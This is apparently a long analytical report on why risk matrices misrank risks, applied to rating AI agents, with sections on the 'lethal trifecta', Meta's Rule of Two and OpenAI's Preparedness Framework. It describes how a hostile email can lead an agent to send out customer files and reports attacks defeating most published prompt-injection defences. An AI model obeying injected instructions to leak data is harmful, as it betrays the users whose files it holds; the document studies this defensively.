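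Defined bands also remove the puzzle about risks A and B, because the levels then stand for real quantities and the labels no longer matter. Suppose the firm uses the National Risk Register's likelihoods and ARC's losses. Risk B then has a yearly likelihood of 0.2% to 1% and a loss of $10,000 to $100,000, so its expected loss is between $20 and $1,000 a year. Risk A has a likelihood under 0.2% and a loss above $1 million. If A's likelihood is 0.1% and its loss is $2 million, its expected loss is $2,000 a year and it ranks above B. If its likelihood is instead 0.0005%, its expected loss is $10 a year and it ranks below B. The two risks now have a correct order, but the bands are too wide to determine it, and Cox's theorem shows that careful design can't fully remove this kind of problem.

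When one scale covers several kinds of harm, its anchors also imply how much of one harm is as bad as a given amount of another, and these comparisons can be inconsistent. Level 2 of the Delphi study's severity scale covers losses of up to $1 million or breaches of up to 1,000 people's identifiable data, so its upper limits equate one person's data with $1,000. Level 3 extends to $100 million or 1 million people, which equates one person's data with $100. The experts who used the scale may not have noticed this tenfold difference. A firm can choose more consistent anchors, but it still has to decide how many leaked personnel files are as bad as a missed payment, and its staff and its finance director will probably disagree.

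## Why a risk matrix can rank risks in the wrong order

Even if the firm defines every band with numbers and its raters agree on every level, its matrix can still give the smaller of two risks the higher rating. Risk analysts call this fault *ranking reversal*. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, traced it to the shape of the grid, so better definitions can make it rarer but can't remove it. The proof uses little more than multiplication, and Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* explains it step by step.

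### Curves of equal risk

Cox treats risk as probability times severity, with both on a scale from 0 to 1. A risk with a probability of 0.8 and a severity of 0.3 scores 0.24, the same as one with a probability of 0.4 and a severity of 0.6. On a graph, all the combinations that score 0.24 form a curve that slopes downwards, because a more severe harm has to be less likely for the product to stay the same. The edges of the matrix's cells are vertical or horizontal and can't follow this curve, so the curve cuts through cells, and each cell contains both larger and smaller risks.

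Ideally, equal risks would get equal ratings. The curves rule that out, so Cox asks for something weaker:

- *Weak consistency*: every risk in a red cell is larger than every risk in a green cell.
- *Betweenness*: if a risk's probability and severity both rise gradually, it can't pass from green to red without going through another colour.
- *Consistent colouring*: a cell is green if it contains risks as small as those in other green cells and none as large as those in any red cell. A mirror-image rule decides which cells are red. Cells that lie between red and green, or overlap with both, get an intermediate colour.

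### The only permitted 3×3 grid

Under weak consistency, a red cell can't share an edge with a green one. Suppose a green cell is immediately to the left of a red cell, the edge between them is at a severity of 0.5, and both cover probabilities from 0.5 to 1. A risk with severity 0.49 and probability 0.9 is green, and multiplying the two gives 0.441. A risk with severity 0.51 and probability 0.6 is red, but its product is 0.306. The green risk is larger, which weak consistency doesn't allow, and the same reversal can happen at any edge shared by a red and a green cell.

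A matrix therefore needs at least three colours. The bottom left cell is green and the top right cell is red, so with only two colours, any path between them that moves one cell at a time must cross an edge from green to red.

Red also cannot appear in the left column or the bottom row, where severity or probability goes down to zero. A red cell there would contain risks close to zero, which are smaller than many risks in the green corner.

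In a grid with three equal bands on each side, these rules settle the colour of every cell:

1. The centre cell touches the green bottom left cell at a corner. If the centre were red, a risk could cross that corner straight from green to red, so betweenness forbids it.
2. Any red cell must now be in the top right part of the grid, where risks start at 0.22 or higher. The two cells that share an edge with the bottom left cell contain risks from 0 to 0.22, so they are green.
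3. Those two cells touch the top middle and right middle cells at a corner, so neither of these can be red. Only the top right cell is left, and its risks start at 0.44.
4. The top left and bottom right cells contain risks from 0 to 0.33, so they are green too.
5. The remaining three cells touch the red cell along an edge or at a corner, so they can't be green. They are yellow.

The result, with the range of risk in each cell, looks like this:

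| Probability | Severity 0 to 0.33 | Severity 0.33 to 0.67 | Severity 0.67 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.67 to 1 | Green: 0 to 0.33 | Yellow: 0.22 to 0.67 | Red: 0.44 to 1 |
| 0.33 to 0.67 | Green: 0 to 0.22 | Yellow: 0.11 to 0.44 | Yellow: 0.22 to 0.67 |
| 0 to 0.33 | Green: 0 to 0.11 | Green: 0 to 0.22 | Green: 0 to 0.33 |

Weak consistency and betweenness are not enough to force this pattern, although Eight to Late says at one point that they are. A grid with one green corner, one red corner and seven yellow cells satisfies both. Consistent colouring is the condition that turns the left column and bottom row green.

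For larger grids, the theorem requires the left column and bottom row to be green and allows no red in the second column from the left or the second row from the bottom. A 4×4 grid also has only one permitted colouring, with seven green cells, five yellow and four red. A 5×5 grid has two, according to Krisper.

NIST's 2002 grid, which the security officer used for the office agent, has exactly the permitted 3×3 pattern.

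### The errors that remain

Green risks go up to 0.33 in the permitted grid, but yellow ones start at 0.11. If the corrupted payment records have a probability of 0.33 and a severity of 0.99, multiplying the two gives a risk of 0.327. If the missed deadline has 0.34 for both, its risk is 0.116. The officer would correctly rate the payment records LOW (green) and the deadline MEDIUM (yellow), although the first risk is nearly three times the size of the second. Yellow and red overlap in the same way, between 0.44 and 0.67.

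How often a matrix ranks two risks in the wrong order depends on where they fall on the grid. If risks were scattered evenly, the green risk would be larger in only about 3% of green-yellow pairs, and the yellow risk would be larger in about 2% of yellow-red pairs. Coarseness would be the bigger weakness, since about 43% of all pairs would share a colour. Just 12% would consist of a red and a green risk, the only combination whose order the colours guarantee. Cox says typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare less than 10% of random pairs.

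*Range compression* means giving the same rating to risks of very different size. It is worst in bands without an upper limit, such as the one that included both a $20 million loss and a $50 billion oil disaster. Wolters Kluwer describes a severity table from the International Civil Aviation Organization that has no separate category for one or two deaths, so they go in the same category as the loss of an aircraft with mass casualties.

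An open-ended band can also reverse a ranking. In an example that Krisper takes from Cox, one machine spills an ounce of fuel five times an hour and another spills ten pounds once a week. The US military's 1993 standard would arguably put both in its highest frequency band. The one-ounce spill has negligible severity, so its risk is MEDIUM. The ten-pound spill has marginal or even critical severity, so its risk is HIGH. But the first machine spills 5 × 24 × 7 = 840 ounces a week, or 52.5 pounds, more than five times as much as the second.

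This reversal happens because the severity rating covers only one spill and the frequency band doesn't show how many spills there are. The same mistake is easy to make when rating a heavily used AI agent, which can make a trivial error thousands of times a week. The firm can avoid this mistake by rating the total harm over a stated period.

### When a matrix does worse than a coin toss

Cox also warns that a matrix can be "worse than useless" when frequency and severity are negatively correlated, meaning that the worse harms tend to be the rarer ones. Take a 2×2 grid that divides both scales at 0.5. It rates a risk LOW if both values are below 0.5, HIGH if both are above, and MEDIUM otherwise. Now suppose that every risk lies on the line where probability equals 0.75 minus severity:

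| Severity | Probability | Risk | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.65 | 0.065 | MEDIUM |
| 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.135 | LOW |
| 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.141 | LOW |
| 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.135 | LOW |
| 0.65 | 0.10 | 0.065 | MEDIUM |

Along this line, the product is largest in the middle, where risks are rated LOW. Every LOW risk is above 0.125 and every MEDIUM risk is below it. A manager who used the grid to decide which of a LOW and a MEDIUM risk was larger would always be wrong, while one who tossed a coin would be right half the time.

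The wrong ranking in this example depends on the grid's colouring as well as the correlation. The permitted 3×3 grid orders the risks on this line correctly, because its centre is yellow and its far corners are green. Many 3×3 grids, including MATRA's, rate those corners MEDIUM. If such a grid had equal bands, every MEDIUM risk in its corners on this line would be smaller than the LOW risks beside them, with the boundary at 0.056. MATRA's bands have no numbers, so nobody can tell whether its ratings have this fault. Even the permitted grid can rank risks in the wrong order if they follow a sharply bent curve with the largest products at the ends.

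Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, tested for this problem using Canadian data on twelve infections that blood transfusions can transmit. Frequency and severity had a correlation of −0.81, the kind of strong negative correlation Cox warned about. The low category covered risks from 0.003 to 3, which is severe range compression, but the matrix still separated the low and medium infections correctly. A reversal appeared only after the researchers added four artificial infections based on a curve fitted to the data. Two of these got a medium rating with risks of 0.21 and 0.50, while TT virus, which is common but mild, got a low rating with a risk of 3. The researchers chose the severity values, which ranged from 10 to 100,000, so the quantitative ranking partly reflects their judgement.

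Frequency and severity are likely to be negatively correlated among the harms on an AI risk register. Vatanpour and colleagues point out that risk management makes serious harms rarer, and Rozell (2015), in *A Cautionary Note on Qualitative Risk Ranking of Homeland Security Threats*, considers the pattern common in assessments of terrorism. Talbot (2023), in *Yet another article about risk matrices*, observes that organisations usually deal with frequent, severe risks before they reach the register, and leave out rare, trivial ones. Talbot uses this to explain why so many ratings cluster in the middle of the grid, but it also means that the remaining risks tend to run from frequent and mild to rare and severe, which is the correlation Cox warned about.

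For an office agent that misformats letters every day and might one day corrupt the payment records, the more likely harm is the less severe one. Other AI harms don't follow this pattern. The officer rated disclosure of the personnel files high on both scales. The three psychiatrists who rated mental health replies gave likelihood and severity scores that rose together, although this may reflect how people rate more than the harms themselves.

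The sign of the correlation between likelihood and severity also doesn't show which harms cause the most expected damage. If harms that are ten times worse are a hundred times rarer, small failures account for most of the expected damage, but if the worse harms are only half as common, they account for most of it. Incident databases can't show which is the case for AI without a count of how often the systems are used. A firm that has kept its raters' likelihood and severity estimates can at least plot them to check for a negative correlation before it relies on the matrix's colours.

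### Rare catastrophes on an equal-band scale

Under the theorem, a matrix with equal bands must have green in every cell of the bottom row, the lowest band of probability, however severe the harm. The highest chance of catastrophe in the Delphi study, 21.5% within five years for dangerous capabilities, falls in the lowest third of the probability scale, so a 3×3 matrix that the theorem permits would show it as green. More bands help only a little. A firm would need at least 100 equal bands to get a 1% risk out of the bottom row, and the second row still couldn't contain red.

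Green here means small compared with the rest of the grid. If the severity scale ends at one million deaths, a 1% chance of the worst outcome is 10,000 expected deaths, which is green because yellow starts at about 111,000. A harm certain to kill 300,000 people would also be green, because its severity puts it in the left column. JPT reports that green means "acceptable" in the oil industry, but nobody would accept either of these risks just because it was rated green on such a scale.

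Organisations often ignore the rule. In an example from the New Zealand Government's *Initial risk ratings*, a severe harm that will "almost never" happen is orange, the second-highest of four levels. Most safeguards make an event less likely without making it less severe, so a firm could keep adding them and never get the rating below orange. Primatech's *Designing Risk Matrices*, which gives advice on chemical plants and similar industrial processes, recommends setting the lowest likelihood level so that even the most severe event needs no further action there. This works only if that level is very low, which isn't possible with equal bands.

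### Tenfold bands

Most designers who want to cover rare disasters use *logarithmic* axes, on which each band is a fixed multiple of the one below. Levine (2012), in *Improving risk matrices*, found that these distinguish better between hazards that differ greatly in size, and that they ease some of the problems with linear axes. The lowest band no longer has to reach zero, so the argument that made the bottom row green doesn't apply. (It returns if the lowest band is open-ended, such as "less than one in a million".)

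*Addressing Issues in the Design and Use of Risk Matrices* (Baybutt, 2015) gives an example matrix for industrial accidents. Its likelihood bands rise tenfold at each step, from once in 100 million years to once in 100 years, and its severity bands rise tenfold from one death to 1,000. Each cell shows how many tenfold reductions in risk the plant needs. An accident that could kill up to 1,000 people and happens up to once in a million years needs two, a hundredfold reduction in all, while one that kills a single person at the same frequency is tolerable. In this matrix, 1,000 deaths count as exactly 1,000 times as bad as one, so the rare disaster is marked for reduction without any extra weight for large accidents.

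On logarithmic axes the curves of equal risk become straight diagonal lines. They still don't follow the edges of the cells, so reversals remain, but they have a limit. With tenfold bands on both axes, two neighbouring cells might look like this:

| | Lower-rated cell | Higher-rated cell |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly probability | 1% to 10% | 10% to 100% |
| Loss | $100,000 to $1 million | $100,000 to $1 million |
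| Expected loss a year | $1,000 to $100,000 | $10,000 to $1 million |

A 9.9% chance of losing $990,000 gets a lower rating than a 10.1% chance of losing $101,000, even though its expected loss is almost ten times as large (about $98,000 compared with $10,200). If the designer gives every cell on a diagonal the same rating, a risk can be at most ten times as large as one rated a step higher, and risks two diagonals apart can't be ranked in the wrong order.

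Narrower bands reduce the error. Twofold bands limit it to a factor of two, but covering a millionfold range takes about 20 of them, and few raters could choose between so many. If the officer's estimates could easily be wrong by a factor of ten, a tenfold reversal adds an error of about the same size. Tenfold bands are then reasonable for sorting trivial risks from grave ones, but poor for deciding which of two middling risks to fix first.

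### Counting disasters for more than their size

Some people don't accept that risk is probability times severity. A single accident that kills 1,000 people may seem worse than 1,000 accidents that kill one person each, and Primatech notes that companies often build this aversion to large accidents into their decision rules. Wall (2011) argues more generally in *The Trouble With Risk Matrices* that defining a risk requires knowing how much each outcome matters to the decision maker, as well as the outcomes and their probabilities.

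The objection has some force, since a firm can reject Cox's formula, but the matrix still ranks these two risks in the wrong order if the firm squares the severity, so that a harm twice as bad counts four times as much. The corrupted payment records then come to 0.33 × 0.99² = 0.323, and the missed deadline to 0.34 × 0.34² = 0.039. The green risk is now about eight times the yellow one, compared with less than three times under Cox's formula.

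The firm could fix this reversal by turning the bottom right cell yellow, but that would create another. The cell also contains a harm with a probability of 0.01 and a severity of 0.99, which has a risk of about 0.01. A harm with a probability of 0.99 and a severity of 0.33 would still be green, although its risk is higher, at 0.108.

The same is true of any measure that rises with both probability and severity, because its curves of equal risk must slope downwards. Extra factors don't help either. Rozell compares two biological agents on three factors, each scored from 1 to 6, where 3 and 4 are medium and 5 and 6 are high. The agent with scores of 3, 3 and 6 gets medium, medium and high, and so looks worse than the one with 4, 4 and 4, which gets three mediums. If the factors multiply, the second agent is worse, by 64 to 54. (Rozell prints 36 for the first agent, but the order is the same.)

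Psychology doesn't clearly support giving disasters extra weight either. Wall recommends a model of preference from Kahneman and Tversky in which losses count two to five times as much as gains. That multiplier applies to every loss, so it doesn't change the order of two losses. The model also makes people less sensitive to each further loss as the total grows. With the exponent of 0.7 that Wall uses in an example, a loss ten times as large feels only about five times as bad. The model describes how people tend to choose, and a firm may have good reasons to choose differently, such as being unable to recover from bankruptcy. But it should then state the weight it gives to disasters, since a reader can't work it out from a red cell.

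### Talbot's defence

Talbot accepts Cox's conclusions within their scope and approvingly quotes Cox's advice to use matrices with caution, but objects that critics choose badly made matrices and then study them in isolation. Talbot says that hardly anyone uses a 2×2 grid, and that an organisation following the international risk standard, ISO 31000, evaluates each risk after the analysis instead of spending money according to its colour on the matrix. Long lists are also avoidable, since in Talbot's experience combining overlapping entries reduces registers of several hundred risks to between 30 and 50.

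The point about 2×2 grids is fair, since the permitted 3×3 grid passes the test that the 2×2 grid fails. But even the best possible 3×3 colouring put the payment records and the deadline in the wrong order. Professionals also often recommend badly designed matrices. JPT reports that most of the 30 oil-industry papers failed to assign colours consistently. A shorter list doesn't prevent reversals either, since even 20 risks make 190 pairs to compare.

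Talbot's strongest argument is that the evaluation after the rating can correct the matrix's error. For example, an analyst can go back to the payment records, see a severity near the top of the scale and check whether the backups work. To do this, the analyst needs to see the likelihood and the severity. A risk register includes both, but a capability-harm heatmap leaves them out, so Talbot's defence applies better to the officer's worksheet than to the coloured table the managers see.

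Neither critics nor defenders of risk matrices can show how often people notice during evaluation that a matrix has ranked two risks in the wrong order. Cox found little rigorous research on whether matrices improve decisions, and Talbot found little on their benefits. Talbot adds that many successful organisations use them, but this is weak evidence that they help, since unsuccessful organisations may use them just as much.

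### Warnings that someone can score

One way to test a risk matrix is to compare its ratings with what happens. In *Warnings based on risk matrices*, Taggart and Wilke (2025), of Australia's Bureau of Meteorology, made this possible for weather warnings. Their framework changes what the forecaster has to enter.

In their example for heavy rain in Sydney, the severity columns are nested: more than 100 millimetres in a day, more than 150, and more than 200. The forecaster chooses a likelihood band for each column, with boundaries at 10%, 40% and 70%, and the city gets the highest warning level among the chosen cells. Nesting prevents a forecast from ranking too low because its probability is split between columns. Suppose the columns were separate and a forecaster gave moderate, severe and extreme rain a 9% chance each. All three would fall in the lowest band, so there would be no warning.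 A forecast with an 11% chance of moderate rain and no chance of anything worse would produce a warning. With nested columns, the first forecast has a 27% chance of at least moderate rain, so it produces a warning too.

The left column and bottom row have the lowest level, as in Cox's theorem, but for a more practical reason. Severe weather always has some small probability, so a higher level in the bottom row would mean a permanent warning.

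The boundaries can be based on how bad each kind of error is. If a missed flood is four times as bad as a false alarm, the town should get a warning when the probability of a flood is at least 1/(1 + 4), or 20%. The penalty is then 0.2 for a false alarm and 0.8 for a miss. A forecaster who believes the probability is *q* expects a penalty of 0.2 × (1 − *q*) from warning and 0.8 × *q* from not warning. Warning has the lower expected penalty exactly when *q* is above 20%, so forecasters get the best expected score by entering what they believe. Taggart and Wilke add up these penalties over all the boundaries in the matrix. They note that multiplying certainty by severity doesn't reward honest forecasts in this way, which they regard as the essence of Cox's criticism.

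Taggart and Wilke tested the score on a million simulated days with six imaginary forecasters. The forecaster with the best information who followed the rules had the lowest average penalty, 0.066. Two others with the same information, one who warned too readily and one who warned too seldom, both averaged 0.069. A forecaster with poorer information averaged 0.188, and one who never warned averaged 0.418. Taggart and Wilke also applied the method to rain from Tropical Cyclone Jasper in 2023, using 177 rain gauges. The ranking of the forecasting systems sometimes changed with the weight given to each boundary, so they advise fixing the weights before anyone sees the results.

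An office firm could use most of this. Its columns might be at least 1, at least 10 and at least 100 personal files sent to the wrong person in a quarter. The officer would give a probability for each column and compare it with the count three months later. After a few years, the firm would know whether its ratings were better than always writing LOW.

The method is much less useful for catastrophes. If the lowest boundary is 10%, a rater who thinks the chance is 0.1% and one who thinks it is 9% get the same score whatever happens. The firm could add a boundary at 1%, but if the true chance is 0.5% a year, it would have to wait 200 years on average for the first event.

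## Capabilities that are dangerous in combination

Any risk matrix can rank two risks in the wrong order. A capability-harm heatmap has a further fault because it rates each capability separately, while many harms require several capabilities at once.

Suppose the office firm addresses its HIGH cell by blocking the agent's access to the personnel folder. The officer then redraws the table with three narrower rows: reading customer files, reading email from outside the firm, and sending messages. An outsider could hide instructions in an email to obtain customer files. This requires all three capabilities, because the agent must read the email to receive the instructions, read the files, and send them out. If the officer rates the capabilities separately, each one could reasonably be LOW, even though an agent with all three can leak the files.

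The officer could instead rate each row as if the agent also had the other two capabilities. All three cells might then be HIGH for the same danger. Either way, the manager wouldn't learn that removing any one of the three capabilities prevents the leak.

### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Simon Willison, the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", uses *lethal trifecta* to mean an AI agent's combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally (Willison, 2025, *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*). The combination is dangerous because language models can't reliably distinguish their user's instructions from instructions in a document they are reading. Vendors have usually fixed reported cases by blocking the way data could be sent out, but they can't do this for customers who connect tools from different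 suppliers. Willison advises those customers to avoid the combination entirely.

One row of a matrix can cover more than one ingredient. An email tool can supply both private data and untrusted content, and Willison describes a connector to the code-hosting site GitHub that supplied all three. Two of the ingredients involve only reading, which can look harmless. For example, *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (2026), a proposal for limiting which tools an agent can see, rates every read-only tool LOW.

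Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the idea into a design rule. Until developers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have at most two of these properties in one session:

- It can process untrustworthy inputs.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change things outside itself or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three capabilities should be supervised, for example by a person who approves its actions. The office agent needs all three. The firm could let it read email only from trusted senders, keep customer files away from it, or have staff approve its messages. A firm that has to answer strangers' questions about their orders will probably choose staff approval.

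Meta's third property is broader than Willison's because it includes changing things as well as sending data out, so the rule also covers an attacker who wants to delete records. Willison (2025), in *Prompt injection*, welcomed this but objected that an agent with untrusted inputs and the power to change things can do harm even without private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that the second property covers any system that matters, so an agent without it could change things only somewhere isolated, such as a sandbox. This answers the objection but makes the rule depend on someone's judgement about which systems are sensitive. Meta also relabelled the pairs in its diagram from "safe" to "lower risk".

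A firm might keep all three properties and add a filter against malicious instructions. Willison describes an October 2025 study in which researchers, including some from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 published defences. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. The success rates originally reported for most of the 12 were near zero. A LOW rating that relies on such a filter therefore needs better evidence than the vendor's own test.

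### Counting the combinations

A matrix with ten capabilities has ten rows, but those capabilities form 45 pairs and 120 triples. With three harm columns, the officer would have to rate 30 cells for single capabilities and another 495 for the pairs and triples. The 13 capabilities in Singapore's ARC framework form 78 pairs and 286 triples. Khoo and colleagues acknowledge the problem and say that a common kind of residual risk comes from two or more capabilities interacting.

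Most combinations of capabilities are harmless, so the task is to find the few that aren't. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) models capabilities as present or absent, with rules for what each combination makes possible. Suppose a forbidden outcome needs capabilities A and B. An agent with only one of them can't reach it, but an agent with both can. This is enough to prove that two safe sets of capabilities can form an unsafe one, so even careful checks of each separate component can't guarantee that the whole system is safe. Spera notes that security specialists have studied such combinations for decades.

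In Spera's model, removing a capability from a safe set never makes it unsafe. A firm therefore needs to list only the *minimal* unsafe combinations, those that become safe if any one capability is removed. To confirm that a triple is minimal, the officer has to check the triple and its three pairs. Spera classes this test as computationally hard, but a set of *n* capabilities needs only *n* + 1 checks, and Spera's algorithm does each one quickly. The list can be long, with up to 252 entries for ten capabilities. Real agents can also break the model's assumption, because an agent that loses the ability to ask a supervisor may become more dangerous.

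Spera also examined 900 records of AI systems using several tools and found that 42.6% included a step that needed several earlier capabilities together. Such steps are evidently common in ordinary work, but the figure doesn't show how many are dangerous.

### One rating for the whole agent

Managers often want a single rating for an agent. The officer could take the highest cell, average the cells or count the HIGH ones, and these rules can disagree. Liu, Saxena and Asthana (2026), in *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*, which is unrelated to Singapore's ARC, score typical agents from 1 (low) to 3 (high) on twelve dimensions, such as autonomy, reversibility and data sensitivity. Four of their profiles compare as follows:

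| Type of agent | Highest score | Average | Number of HIGH scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical, such as a self-driving car | HIGH | 1.92 | 4 |
| Tool-using | HIGH | 2.08 | 2 |
| Decision support | HIGH | 1.42 | 1 |
| Payments and commerce | MEDIUM | 1.25 | 0 |

The average makes the tool-using agent the riskiest, the count makes it the physical agent, and the highest score can't separate the top three.

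Liu and colleagues give the whole agent a HIGH rating if any dimension is HIGH, because they think no number of low scores should offset a high one. An average would hide the decision-support agent's access to regulated data. But this rule also lets one doubtful score decide the result. Liu and colleagues describe the payment agent as executing payments, yet they give its authority to act a 1, the score for read-only or advisory systems. Under their rubric, full authority over transactions scores a 3. With that correction, the average rises only from 1.25 to 1.42, but the overall rating changes from MEDIUM to HIGH.

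*Recursive Governance* (2026), a scheme for ranking a company's agents, warns that simply adding up scores can put an agent in the top tier just because it has dozens of harmless tools. With the scheme's weights, eleven tools that only read internal data would score 5.5, more than the 5 for a tool that makes irreversible wire transfers. The scheme therefore caps the total.

The trifecta won't trigger any of these rules if the officer has rated its three rows separately and each is LOW. The highest rating and the average are then both LOW, and no row is HIGH.

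### When harms share a cause

Many LOW cells need not add up to a LOW total, even if no capabilities interact. Suppose a table has 30 cells, each with a 2% chance of harm a year. If the harms are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.98³⁰, or about 45%. Now suppose instead that all 30 have a single cause, such as a faulty update to the agent's language model, so that they happen together or not at all:

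| In one year | Independent harms | One shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of harms | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Chance of at least one | 45% | 2% |
| Chance of five or more | 0.03% | 2% |

The heatmap and the expected number of harms are the same whether the harms are independent or share a cause. But a firm that could absorb four harms and not five would be in trouble about once in 3,300 years if the harms were independent, and once in 50 years if they shared a cause. Real agents fall somewhere between full independence and a single shared cause.

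A shared cause matters even more when a harm needs several steps. If three independent steps each have a 10% chance of success, all three succeed 0.1% of the time. If the steps always succeed or fail together, the figure is 10%, a hundred times higher. MATRA's rule of taking the lowest likelihood among an attacker's objectives gives the right answer in the second case.

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman et al., 2026), a report that draws on a workshop with 22 experts, says such dependence is likely for AI. Capabilities "tend to move in tandem", so an AI model that is good at one step of a cyberattack is probably good at the others. Most current risk models nevertheless assume independence, partly because correlations are so laborious to estimate. A risk model with ten uncertain quantities has 45 pairwise correlations.

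### Several agents and cascading failures

Firms can also spread a dangerous combination over several agents. Suppose one agent reads outside email and writes summaries for the order system, while another reads those summaries and customer files and sends messages. A summary can carry an outsider's words from the first agent to the second. A hurried officer might miss this and decide that each agent satisfies Meta's rule, because the first can't see customer files and the second never opens outside email.

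Liu and colleagues rate a group of agents as high as its highest-rated member, so two MEDIUM agents would make a MEDIUM group. Spera instead pools the members' capabilities and calls the group unsafe if the pool contains a minimal unsafe combination. This method would flag the two office agents, but it would also flag agents that never exchange information. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) proposes a similar check, at the design stage, of the permissions held across a company's agents, to find combinations that need an approval step or tighter access.

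Failures can also spread without an attacker. Suppose a sales agent misreads an order for 100 chairs as 1,000, a purchasing agent orders 1,000, and a payment agent pays the supplier. The purchasing and payment agents did their jobs correctly, and separate heatmaps for them might be right in every cell.

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) connects such *cascading failures* to the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of normal accidents. According to the theory, small failures can interact to cause a disaster in a complex, tightly coupled system even when each component appears to work as intended. Tight coupling means that one step follows another with little time to intervene. The office firm could loosen the coupling by holding large payments for a day. This safeguard applies to the connection between agents, so it has no obvious row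 in a heatmap.

Jackson and colleagues argue that studying capabilities in isolation misses these interactions and can make estimates too high as well as too low. For instance, an agent that checks orders before payment would make the sales agent's mistake less costly than its row suggests. Their report concerns catastrophic misuse and loss of control, but the reasoning also applies to the chair example.

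### Possible repairs

The simplest fix is to add rows for known dangerous combinations. *When Safe Skills Collide* (2026), a study of add-on skills for agents, lists ten combinations of eight capabilities, out of 84 possible pairs and triples. Seven are pairs, and each of the three triples contains one of those pairs, so seven rows would flag the same agents as ten. Seven rows fit on a heatmap, but they would also flag many useful agents. One pair, for example, is reading files and sending data over a network, which many useful agents have to do. The paper's version of the trifecta also leaves out untrusted content, because an agent's exposure to it depends on how someone uses the agent. The officer would have to add that from knowledge of the deployment.

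A larger change is to replace capability rows with scenarios. Chin does this for six catastrophic risks by mapping the path from hazard to harm. Engineers often work backward with a fault tree, starting from an unwanted outcome and finding the smallest combinations of failures that could cause it. For the office agent, a row could read "an outsider's email leads the agent to send out customer files". It would have its own likelihood and severity and list the three capabilities the scenario needs, so the manager could see which one to remove.

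Scenarios cover only what somebody has thought of. Workshop participants suggested that many current methods may in effect give a lower bound on risk, because they include only a fraction of the possible scenarios. These methods can still show which of two safeguards is more useful, but a table of scenarios with no red cells doesn't establish that an agent is safe.

Limits on permitted combinations, such as Meta's rule, avoid this difficulty for the dangers they cover. The officer doesn't need to estimate a likelihood or imagine how an attacker might phrase an instruction, and the limit doesn't go out of date when attackers become better equipped. For a combination as well understood as the trifecta, a limit is a better safeguard than a rating.

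Following the rule makes an agent somewhat less useful, and Meta warns that a compliant design can still fail if a user approves a warning without reading it. The rule also isn't meant to prevent an agent's own mistakes. In the officer's original HIGH cell, the agent shows personnel files to the wrong colleagues. No outsider is involved, so an agent that reads only trusted internal material could satisfy the rule and still make this mistake every week.

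## Ratings as triggers for decisions

Meta's Rule of Two doesn't allow an agent with all three properties to run without supervision. A firm can attach decisions to ratings in the same way. Suppose the office firm has blocked access to the personnel folder and now adopts a rule that no agent goes into service while any cell is HIGH. The cell for messages and loss of privacy is MEDIUM. If the officer raises its likelihood by one level, the cell becomes HIGH and the agent has to stay switched off, whereas without the rule the new rating wouldn't trigger any decision.

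A *risk threshold* is a level of risk or capability at which an organisation has said it will act. Teams use ARC's relevance thresholds to choose which risks to work on. The largest AI developers have published thresholds that determine whether they may release a model, and sometimes whether they may continue training it.

### Capability, risk and residual risk

A threshold can apply to three different things, which published ratings often describe with the same words. Take a model that is good at breaking into computers:

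| What the rating covers | Question for the rater | What would lower the rating |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Can the model break into a well-protected system? | Only a weaker model |
| Risk before safeguards | How likely and how bad would attacks be if anyone could use the model freely? | Fewer attackers, or better-defended targets |
| Residual risk | How likely and how bad would they be with refusals, monitoring and restricted access in place? | Better safeguards |

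Capability is easier to test than residual risk, but residual risk is what the public is exposed to. A rule based only on capability would block the release of a dangerous model however good its safeguards were, while a rule based only on residual risk would depend entirely on the developer's opinion of its own safeguards. Developers therefore tend to use a capability rating to determine when safeguards are required, and a judgement about residual risk to determine whether those safeguards are good enough.

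### Two versions of OpenAI's framework

In December 2023, OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework, its policy on catastrophic risks (OpenAI, 2023). Under this policy, OpenAI rated each model low, medium, high or critical, once before safeguards and once after, in four categories: cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. OpenAI could deploy a model only if all its ratings after safeguards were medium or below, and could develop it further only if they were high or below. Because both sets of ratings used the same scale, readers could see how much OpenAI thought the safeguards had reduced the risk.

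The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has only two levels, and both describe capability. A model reaches *High* if it significantly increases the risk of severe harm through existing routes. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. A model reaches *Critical* if it creates a meaningful risk of a new kind of route to such harm, with no ready precedent. A High model needs adequate safeguards before release, and a Critical model also needs them during development.

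These levels are more concrete than a HIGH in most heatmaps. For AI self-improvement, a model reaches High if its effect is equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024. It reaches Critical, under one of two definitions, if it produces a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and sustains that pace for several months.

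According to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company dropped the low and medium levels so that each remaining level would lead to a specific commitment. That makes sense for a trigger, since a level that leads to no action is unnecessary. But when a model moved from low to medium, readers could see that a danger was growing while there was still time to prepare, whereas "below High" covers both a harmless model and one that is a few weeks of training from the High threshold.

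The 2025 version also stopped tracking persuasion. OpenAI now tracks a capability only if the risk is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with the tools of 2021, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. It decided that persuasion didn't meet these criteria, and that it would deal with the problem through its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, found this argument "entirely unpersuasive". In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, he points to OpenAI's 2023 definition of critical persuasion as content effective enough to convince almost anyone to act on a belief. A model that could produce such content would seem capable of severe harm by any definition. He accepts that society has to supply part of the response, but doesn't think this excuses OpenAI from tracking the capability.

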